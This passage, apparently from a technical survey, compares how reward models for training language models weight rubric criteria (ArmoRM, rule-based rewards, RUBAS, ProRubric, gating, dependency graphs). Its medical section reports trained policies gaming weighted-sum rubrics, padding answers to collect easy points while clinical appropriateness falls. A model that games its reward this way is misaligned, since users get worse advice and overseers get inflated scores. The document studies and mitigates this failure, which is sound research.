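OpenAI's rule-based rewards work partly like rules and partly like principles. The response type determines whether a proposition applies, as a rule would. A proposition that applies then works more like a principle, because high scores elsewhere can outweigh it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal in which both relevance and weight depend on the particular prompt and pair of answers. This is an untested assumption in a theoretical argument. The weights of key qualities should approach 1 and those of irrelevant qualities should approach 0, which leaves little room for one relevant quality to count more than another.

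### Fixed criteria with changing weights

The reward model ArmoRM uses the same criteria for every prompt and changes only their weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe answer and much less when a user wants help with a maths problem.

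An 8-billion-parameter language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer on top of it predicts 19 ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers fitted this layer to absolute ratings from eight datasets. A small second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

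$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big).$$

The subtraction corrects for the tendency of most ratings to rise with verbosity. The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity. They then froze everything except the gate and trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from ten datasets. The weights are therefore not written by hand but learned to best predict those preferences. The gate never outputs exactly zero, so even an irrelevant rating gets a tiny weight.

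ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for a conventional reward model of the same size and family. Wang and colleagues credit both the ratings and the gate for the gain, but they don't report a version with fixed weights, so the gate's share is unknown. Liu and colleagues later reported that ArmoRM averaged 69.2 on their four sets of preference tests, close to the 69.9 that DeepSeek-GRM reached with a single round of judging. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and training data, but fixed criteria with changing weights were evidently competitive with principles written for each case.

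*Mecellem Models* (2026), which presents language models for Turkish law, uses nearly the same design. Its reward model predicts five legal qualities of an answer and weights them with a gate that takes the prompt as input. The gate keeps only the most relevant qualities for each prompt, so it controls relevance as well as weight.

Researchers have also kept the list of rules fixed and varied which ones count as relevant. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) starts with 400 safety rules written by GPT-4 and narrows them to 100 that overlap as little as possible. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model then picks the five critical rules for each prompt and pair of answers.

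*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the successor closest to everyday moral judgement, trains a model to read a conversation and write a weight and criteria for each dimension of emotional support. The model learns from examples and then from human preferences, partly through a reward that depends on the order of its weights but not their sizes. The dimension that appears most often in the preferred answer should have the highest weight, and a dimension absent from that answer shouldn't outweigh one that is present. Each violation lowers the reward by 0.5 from a maximum of 1.

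A reward model is harder to inspect when its weights change with the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, treats ArmoRM as a stress test for this reason. ArmoRM's gate changes what the model rewards from one prompt to the next, so any single summary of what it rewards would be misleading. Developers can still examine the 19 ratings one by one.

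### The methods side by side

| Method | What fixes relevance | What fixes weight | Who or what decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | The prompt's response type | One fit for each response type | Developers choose propositions, an optimiser fits weights | Before training |
| ArmoRM | Nothing, since all 19 ratings always count | A gate that reads the prompt | Researchers choose ratings, preference data trains the gate | When scoring |
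| Rubrics as Rewards (explicit) | The rubric for the prompt | Four labels with preset values | A model picks labels, researchers set their values | Before training |
| Checklist feedback | The checklist for the prompt, plus one fixed item | A number from 0 to 100 | A model | Before training |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles for the prompt and its answers | The judge's overall impression | The judge | When scoring |

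All of these entries are based on the methods' designs, not on experimental results. The experiments mainly test whether one way of setting weights beats another when the criteria are roughly the same. None of them runs all five methods on the same prompts.

A rule-based reward gives every prompt of the same response type the same linear weights. OpenAI's example policy assigns compliance to both a question about stealing a base in baseball and a request for a story about suicide, so an apology has the same weight in both. It assigns soft refusal both to someone who wants to die and to someone who asks for a painless method. The effect of a single fault can still vary between answers, because the class features multiply probabilities together. For example, a judgemental remark lowers the reward less in an answer that has already failed on other grounds. The prompt affects this variation only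 through its response type.

The labels in Rubrics as Rewards let weight change from prompt to prompt, but an Essential criterion can count at most 3.3 times as much as an Optional one. The model that writes the rubric can also change weight less visibly, by writing several criteria about the same thing. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows an equally weighted rubric in which one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, so a less informative answer scores higher than one that explains both benefits and drawbacks.

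Numbers allow finer distinctions. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o reads a question and its rubric before training and assigns weights that add up to 1. Its instructions ask how "relevant and important" each criterion is, which folds relevance and weight into one number. (The method then adjusts these weights during training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the wording of the criteria as well.)

A judge that gives one overall score, as DeepSeek-GRM does, doesn't have to follow any weights it writes down. In the implicit variant of Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues told the judge to consider all the criteria "holistically" and to give lower scores to answers that violate several. They didn't tell it how much more an Essential criterion should count than an Optional one.

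### A request that falls between two categories

Suppose a user writes that they have been very sad lately and asks for a story whose main character dies by suicide. OpenAI's example policy calls for compliance with the story request, but for a soft refusal if the user intends to self-harm. In the policy's example of such intent, the user also says they are very sad but adds that they want to end it all, which this user hasn't said. The moderation model must still assign the request a single response type.

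The automatic labeller chooses compliance slightly more often than people do. In the experiments by Mu and colleagues, it marked 2,855 training prompts for compliance and 479 for soft refusal, while human labellers marked 2,679 and 513. At the reported 85% agreement, human labellers would have chosen some kind of refusal for about 430 of the prompts it marked for compliance.

A story-only answer would tell the story and ignore the sadness. A support-only answer would sympathise, encourage the user to get help and decline to write the story. A combined answer would sympathise, encourage the user to get help and then tell the story without describing a method.

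The example uses the hand-set unit weights that Mu and colleagues tried, because fitted weights depend on the reward model. It leaves out the reward model's own score. If the label is compliance, the story-only and combined answers both count as ideal and score 1, since sympathy doesn't affect the class. The support-only answer refuses a safe request and scores −1/3.

If the label is soft refusal, the required propositions include sympathy, encouragement to seek help and a response to at least part of the request. The support-only answer is now ideal, and the story-only answer falls to −1/3. The combined answer meets all the requirements but lacks a statement, desired by the policy, that the model can't comply, so it would probably count as acceptable with imperfect style and score 1/3. If the judge treated the story as disallowed content, the combined answer would score −1.

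For an ArmoRM-style gate, reduce the 19 ratings to helpfulness and safety. Suppose the story-only answer gets 0.9 and 0.5 on these, the support-only answer 0.3 and 0.95, and the combined answer 0.85 on both. For the rubric and the checklist, suppose a model writes these five criteria:

| Criterion | Label and weight | Checklist importance | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's sadness | Essential, 1.0 | 90 | support-only, combined |
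| Tells the requested story | Essential, 1.0 | 80 | story-only, combined |
| Encourages the user to talk to someone | Important, 0.7 | 70 | support-only, combined |
| Avoids presenting death as a solution | Pitfall, 0.9 | 90 | all three |
| Gives the main character some depth | Optional, 0.3 | 20 | story-only, combined |

The resulting scores are below. Scores can only be compared within a row because the rows use different scales, and the numbers for DeepSeek-GRM are pure guesses.

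| Method | Story-only | Support-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward, compliance label | 1 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Rule-based reward, soft-refusal label | −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Gate, safety weight 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Gate, safety weight 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Rubric with labels | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Checklist, without its fixed item | 54 | 71 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | perhaps 5 | perhaps 6 | perhaps 9 |

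The rule-based reward reverses its ranking of the story-only and support-only answers when the label changes, and it has no intermediate setting. Inconsistent labels would make the reversal less sharp when averaged over many similar prompts. If half the prompts had each label, the story-only and support-only answers would each average 1/3, and the combined answer would average 2/3. The combined answer has the best average whenever more than a third of the prompts, but not all of them, are labelled for compliance. Developers shouldn't rely on this result, because it is an accident of labelling errors.

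The gate can shift the weights gradually as the user sounds more distressed. With these ratings, the story-only answer scores higher than the support-only one until the weight on safety passes about 0.57. But neither rating measures whether the answer acknowledges the user's sadness, and a gate can't add a criterion for this.

A rubric writer can add a criterion for acknowledging sadness, but the scores then depend heavily on its label. If the writer marked it Optional, the story-only answer would score 0.69 and the support-only answer 0.59, which reverses their order. DeepSeek-GRM could rank the two answers in either order without any change to a stated number.

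### The case for weights written for each prompt

Prompt-specific weights are appealing in this example because a rubric can balance both halves of the message, whereas a category has to discard one. This approach will weigh principles better in practice only if the model writing the weights identifies what matters and sets weights that reflect its importance, and if the policy learns that balance.

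Fairly encouraging evidence suggests that models can identify what matters in a task. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use software tools safely, with criteria that GPT-5.1 wrote for each task. To check the criteria, they compared rubrics for 200 tasks with versions that people had revised. Scores under the original and revised rubrics differed by a weighted average of 0.115. Scores under rubrics from GPT-5.1's repeated attempts differed by 0.120, so human revision changed the scores about as much as asking the model again. People mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague. This comparison may slightly overstate the model's ability, since someone revising a rubric can easily overlook what it leaves out.

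*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are models that fix software over many steps. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, write a rubric for each task. They found that it usually picked useful criteria but could put too much weight on secondary behaviour and too little on the task's central failure.

### Whether the numbers track importance

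RUBAS directly tests generated weights in training. Its criteria fall into four groups: which tools the model uses, what inputs ("arguments") it passes to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user. The reward is a weighted average of the group scores. In one version, GPT-5.1 generated the group weights for each task along with the criteria, and in the other, the researchers fixed the weights.

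The generated weights did no better than the fixed ones. Across three policies, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness scores that ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. Most of these gaps are small enough to be noise between training runs. Loye and colleagues conclude that the generated weights were reasonable but added little, and they kept the fixed weights because they are simpler and easier to reproduce.

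This is weaker evidence against situation-dependent weights than it first appears, because the fixed weights in the main experiments still depend on the kind of task. When a task uses all four groups of criteria, their shares of the total weight are:

| Group of criteria | Harmful task | Sensitive task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 50% | 29% | 11% |
| Arguments | 8% | 24% | 11% |
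| Final response | 42% | 18% | 11% |
| Helpfulness | 0% | 29% | 67% |

This scheme resembles OpenAI's response types but usefully adds a middle category for legitimate requests in risky areas. The sad user's request for a story would fit well there. The paper's main text describes the fixed weights in the comparison as shared across tasks, but an appendix gives these three sets, so it isn't entirely clear which the comparison used. Either way, the criteria were specific to each task, so the result is evidence against using a model's estimates of weight, but not against task-specific criteria.

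Gunjal and colleagues' results also support this, since removing the importance labels from their medical rubrics slightly raised the trained policy's score. But a model that is bad at producing weights in one go may still be able to judge importance sensibly, and Yang and colleagues try to elicit those judgments through comparisons. For each pair of criteria, a model judges which matters more for the prompt, or that neither does. It does this twice with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if both answers agree.

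The comparisons go into a matrix $A$. If criterion $i$ beats criterion $j$, then $a_{ij}=\alpha$ and $a_{ji}=1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant greater than 1. A tie or a disagreement gives 1. The weights $w$ are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1:

$$A w=\lambda_{\max}w .$$

If all the comparisons are perfectly consistent, each entry $a_{ij}$ equals the ratio of weights $w_i/w_j$. If they conflict too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the model compares every pair again, given its earlier reasons. The researchers keep the new matrix only if it is more consistent. Each round takes $K(K-1)$ queries for a rubric with $K$ criteria, but the resulting weights apply to every answer to the prompt.

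Yang and colleagues tested this on six sets of preference pairs, removing any existing weights so that every method weighted the same criteria. Their weights consistently predicted preferences better than equal weights or weights that a model assigned directly, and also produced better policies in reinforcement learning. So weights seem to matter when a model estimates them carefully, and the RUBAS result looks more like a failure of the estimates than a sign that weights are unimportant.

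The comparisons only rank the criteria, though, and the sizes of the weights depend on the constant $\alpha$. For the sad user, suppose a model ranks acknowledging the sadness above telling the story, and telling the story above giving the character depth. With $\alpha=2$, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. An answer that tells the story and gives the character depth but ignores the sadness scores 0.51, and beats one that only acknowledges the sadness, which scores 0.49. With $\alpha=3$ and the same ranking, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and the answer that acknowledges the sadness wins by 0.58 to 0.42.

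Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the weights to test results. Their rubrics score unfinished attempts at a coding task, and they fit the weights using earlier attempts at the same task with known test results. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the criteria and some initial weights. A search then looks for weights that rank attempts with better test results above those with worse ones. Each weight is either zero or between 0.5 and 5, and at most six can be above zero, so the fit also determines which criteria are relevant. To make the weights less sensitive to judging errors, the search averages over 200 copies of the scores. In each copy, every score has a 20% chance of moving by one level on a five-level scale.

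The fitted weights identified the better attempt in 72.88% of 3,410 held-out pairs, compared with 66.41% for the model's own weights. This is a good response to RUBAS because it shows that task-specific weights can carry useful information, as long as they are based on something other than the opinion of the model that wrote the rubric.

The reported gain is probably too optimistic, however. Yao and colleagues split the data by pairs rather than by attempts, so both attempts in a held-out pair can also appear in the pairs used for fitting. The fitted weights may therefore already have raised one attempt's score and lowered the other's. When the rubrics scored new attempts during training, they agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs. The researchers caution against comparing the two figures directly because the policy kept changing, but a training reward has to score new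 attempts.

The method also needs several earlier attempts at every task and a reliable result for each attempt. Tests can provide those results for code, but there is no comparable check for a story written for a sad user. Human preferences could replace the tests, but collecting enough of them to fit weights for one prompt would be expensive. OpenAI avoids this problem by fitting weights to all the prompts of one response type together, so those prompts all get the same weights.

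### Whether the policy learns the balance

The policy learns only from which of its answers scored higher, so it can learn how to balance criteria only from prompts where the weights change which answer scores higher. In the story example, the combined answer meets every criterion, so it comes first under any positive weights. Once the policy can write such answers reliably, the difference between an Essential and an Important criterion hardly affects training. This might partly explain why replacing generated weights made so little difference in RUBAS, although the paper doesn't test this.

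Weights matter more when the criteria conflict. If the user adds "please don't tell me to get help", no answer can both respect that request and encourage them to talk to someone. If both criteria had the same label, an answer that met only the first would tie with one that met only the second, whereas different labels would give one of them a higher score. A training set with few such conflicts gives the policy little chance to learn how to resolve them, even if the weights are good.

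In RUBAS, changing which criteria were included had larger effects than changing their weights. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, removing the criteria for a safe final response lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, and removing those for tool use lowered it by 5.7. Removing the criteria for arguments raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered usefulness by 3.8. Switching between generated and fixed weights changed safety by at most 3.0 points for any policy. Some difference is unsurprising, because deleting a group of criteria is a much bigger change than adjusting its weight. Still, the results suggest that a developer with limited time should first check that the right criteria are present.

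The coding results don't show whether fitted weights produce a better policy, because Yao and colleagues didn't train another policy with the unfitted weights. The policy they trained with their rubrics solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts and real test results, and its training used about half as many tokens. Yang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because they report better policies from a method that changes only the weights.

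A policy may improve for reasons other than learning to weigh criteria. A more direct test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in how distressed the user sounds, and check whether the trained policy shifts from storytelling towards support by roughly as much as the weights imply. Neither the RUBAS study nor the coding study includes such a test.

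## How a weighted sum lets one criterion make up for another

In a weighted sum, an answer that misses one criterion can make up the lost points by meeting others. Even well-chosen weights only limit this compensation. For example, a rubric might have one Essential criterion, weighted 1.0 as in Rubrics as Rewards, and six Optional ones weighted 0.3 each, for a total weight of 2.8. An answer that meets only the Essential criterion scores 1.0/2.8, or 0.36. An answer that misses it but meets all six Optional criteria scores 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. Meeting any four of the six is enough to outscore the first answer, with 0.43.

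The Essential criterion outweighs any single Optional one, but it has only 36% of the total weight. It would need a weight above 1.8 to outweigh the other six combined, and each criterion added to the rubric raises that threshold.

Compensation is sometimes acceptable. Someone who asks for gift ideas probably won't mind a long-winded answer if the ideas are good. It becomes a problem when nothing else should make up for the missed criterion. For example, an answer to the parent of a feverish baby should say when to go to hospital, however good the rest of it is. In Dworkin's terms, a weighted sum treats every criterion as a principle, including those that should be rules.

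### Why training favours cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards this kind of compensation. Suppose the policy's answers meet criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all the weights are positive. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Raising $p_i$ therefore increases the reward in proportion to criterion $i$'s share of the total weight. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds the same amount whether the rest of the answer is excellent or dangerous. But some criteria are harder to meet than others. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while almost any model can add a reminder to stay hydrated. If the two criteria have the same weight, adding the reminder is the easier way to increase the reward, so training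 is likely to favour it.

The researchers present this as an argument about what the reward favours, not a proof of what the training algorithm will do. The argument is also incomplete, because an answer can earn the easy points without giving up the hard ones, and the highest reward still goes to an answer that meets every criterion. Training would make answers worse than they were at the start only if the material added to earn easy points did some harm, for example by burying the important advice, and the rubric had no criterion that penalised this.

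The argument leads to a prediction that can be tested without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum with two alternatives. The first sorts the same criteria into groups in which every criterion must be met, and the second is their full method, ProRubric, which also rewrites each group.

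| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key recommendation lowers the score by less than a harmless rewording raises it. If the effects add, an answer that drops the recommendation and names one extra item scores about 6 points higher than an answer with neither change.

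The deletion also lowers the score surprisingly little under ProRubric. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing the recommendation, so they had no credit there to lose.

### Higher coverage, worse clinical answers

In the main experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts with rubrics of roughly 30 criteria each. Each run lasted 300 steps with eight answers per prompt, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

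They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

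| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

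Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

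Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the runs were repeated with regular checkpoints, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, because halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged. But these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't completely rule out an effect of length.

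The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting model. A small penalty reduced coverage without helping appropriateness. A large one restored most of the appropriateness, but the policy then hardly differed from the untrained model in coverage or length.

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not help, even though the researchers also removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria and penalised needless tests. This may be because only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones a little under 40% of the positive weight, so meeting the other criteria could still make up for failing them.

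The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points when scored by Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the judge used in training, compared with 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, were lower throughout but also fell a lot, from 33.7 to 14.4. When the judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

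No physicians rated the trained policies, but on earlier HealthBench answers DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score). Its agreement was weakest on whether a response had the right level of complexity, at 0.45 against 0.57. This is a slight concern because the study is about overlong answers.

The training data isn't the cause either. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, its appropriateness score rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench coverage score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's. Imitation therefore did better on clinical questions than any of the rewards, though it lowered scores on two question-and-answer exams, MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, by more than 5 points each.

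### Where the effect was weak or absent

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing, using four general criteria: the answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how often, excluding undecided pairs, a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum.

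| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, training with the weighted sum clearly helped. In dialogue, the score fell mostly because of the criterion about unhelpful material, but both judges preferred the trained policy overall, so users probably wouldn't see it as a loss. In science, training helped only if completeness is worth the extra length, and the two judges disagreed on that.

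The researchers attribute part of the pattern to what the criteria require. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned 32% as much reward as adding real but unrequested content. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and there was no detectable reward in writing or science. Many science criteria require a particular derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by just mentioning a term. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, at 7.5 criteria on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of rubric length.

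### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining which tests to expect. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|,$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault.

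This changes what each criterion pays. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the expected gain from improving criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\neq i}p_j.$$

Meeting an easy criterion adds almost nothing to the expected reward while the response is likely to fail the rest of the group. Once only one criterion in the group is unmet, meeting it adds the group's whole weight.

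In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on it. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the group fail regardless of what else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. These are the results on the clinical questions:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
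| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score for the original rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, which is good evidence that aggregation matters, at least in medicine. In science, the same change recovered no more than 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method, so rewriting the criteria seems to account for more of the gain there.

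ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the rubric. That description is fair, but a developer who cares mainly about getting the urgent decision right would prefer the untrained model.

The gap remains partly because the groups can still compensate for one another. In a published example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for explaining possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails only the emergency group scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passes only that group scores 0.25.

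A drawback of grouping is that it removes partial credit within a group. In the same example, the emergency group also requires the answer to tell the user not to eat or drink, so an answer that sends the user straight to hospital but omits this instruction gets no credit for the referral.

Losing partial credit matters most early in training, when the policy rarely meets every criterion in a group. If a group has five criteria and the policy meets each one half the time, independently, it meets all five in one answer out of 32. With eight answers per prompt, there is a 78% chance that none of them meets all five, and GRPO then provides no training signal from that group. The single-group version of ProRubric had a similar problem, as all eight answers received the same reward for about two-thirds of prompts.

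Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, though, and the researchers don't claim that the strict version is better. The judge's overall score for the original rubric, the implicit variant from Rubrics as Rewards, matched ProRubric without any grouping. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 47.6 on appropriateness, against 45.8 for ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together, and all-or-nothing credit is only one way to do this.

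Adding one fixed criterion to every rubric helped nearly as much as grouping. The criterion required the answer to address the request, stay in scope and suit the user. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers leave it out of their method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Still, the gain suggests that the harm from the weighted sum was partly due to something missing from the original rubrics.

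### Gates on essential criteria

A gate protects the most important criteria more directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and criteria can receive partial scores. The reward is $R=m\sum_i w_i s_i$, with

$$m=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below } 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria score at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

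Additional criteria can therefore distinguish between good answers, but they can't make up for failing an essential criterion. A second gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

With three sets of training data, the method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training that checked only the final answer. Yu and colleagues also changed how individual criteria were scored and did not test the gate separately, so we don't know how much of this modest gain came from the gate.

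A gate discards even more partial credit than grouping does, because failing one essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. If every sampled answer fails an essential criterion, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from their differences. Yu and colleagues train only on prompts where at least one of eight sampled answers gets no credit on an essential criterion. This ensures some failures to learn from, but it doesn't exclude prompts where all eight answers fail. A good answer also scores zero if the judge wrongly fails it on one essential criterion.

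Loye and colleagues use a milder gate in RUBAS, their rewards for training models to use tools safely. An answer that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score only for the group containing that criterion. The other groups still add their scores, so the answer can make up part of the loss.

### Graphs of dependence

Some criteria only make sense if an answer meets others first. An answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, record these relations in a graph for each rubric. An arrow from criterion $j$ to criterion $i$ means that the credit or penalty for $i$ depends on $j$. If $s_i$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

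$$\hat{s}_i=s_i\prod_{j\to i}\big(\hat{s}_j+(1-\hat{s}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

and the reward is the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of its score that $i$ keeps when $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if $i$ doesn't apply at all without $j$. For example, if a strong prerequisite scores 0.3, a dependent criterion that the judge scored 0.9 keeps $0.9\times(0.3+0.7\times0.2)$, or about 0.40.

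Lv and colleagues compared this method, called GEAR, with a plain weighted sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. Averaged over tests in medicine, writing and law, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. The three methods ranked in the same order with a Llama policy. Randomly rearranging the graph's arrows brought no gain on the medical test, so the content of the graph seems to matter.

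The researchers suggest that hard gating did worse than a plain sum because it throws away deserved partial credit when the judge is uncertain or wrong. A check against human labels supports this. When a prerequisite and the criterion depending on it were both met, GEAR kept 65% of the credit the dependent criterion deserved, while hard gating kept 23%.

Much of GEAR's gain may come from clearer criteria. When Lv and colleagues wrote the same conditions into the text of each criterion and used an ordinary weighted sum, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer who has already identified the dependencies could try this rewording first, since it needs no new formula.

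A graph of this kind records whether one criterion depends on another, not how important each one is. Advice to keep a feverish baby hydrated is valid whether or not the answer also explains when to seek emergency care. A carefully drawn graph might therefore have no arrow between these two criteria, and points for the hydration advice could still make up for the missing explanation. The method also relies on a language model to draw the arrows. People accepted 92% of a sample of 180 arrows as valid, but they didn't check for arrows that the model had left out.

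### Measuring the distance from a perfect answer

Another way to limit compensation is to make one large shortfall count more than several small ones. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, compare every pair of sampled answers on each criterion and calculate how often each answer wins. They then build two reference profiles from the best and worst weighted results on each criterion. If $D^+$ is an answer's distance from the best profile and $D^-$ its distance from the worst, the reward is

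$$R=\frac{D^-}{D^++D^-}.$$

The distances add squared differences before taking the square root, so a single gap of 1.0 counts for more than six gaps of 0.3. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks when trained with this reward, compared with 59.83 when trained with a weighted average of the same win rates. One model judged the answers in both training and the tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences.

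The opening example shows how these rules differ. The comparison assumes that the grouped rule puts the Essential criterion and three Optional ones in one group and the other three Optional ones in another. It also assumes that all six Optional criteria in the graph depend on the Essential one, and that the distance rule's two reference profiles differ by the full weight on each criterion. The last column is for an answer that meets the Essential criterion and the three Optional ones grouped with it.

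| Rule | Essential only | All six Optional | Essential and three Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Groups | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.36 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Graph, strong prerequisite | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Graph, weak prerequisite | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Distance | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

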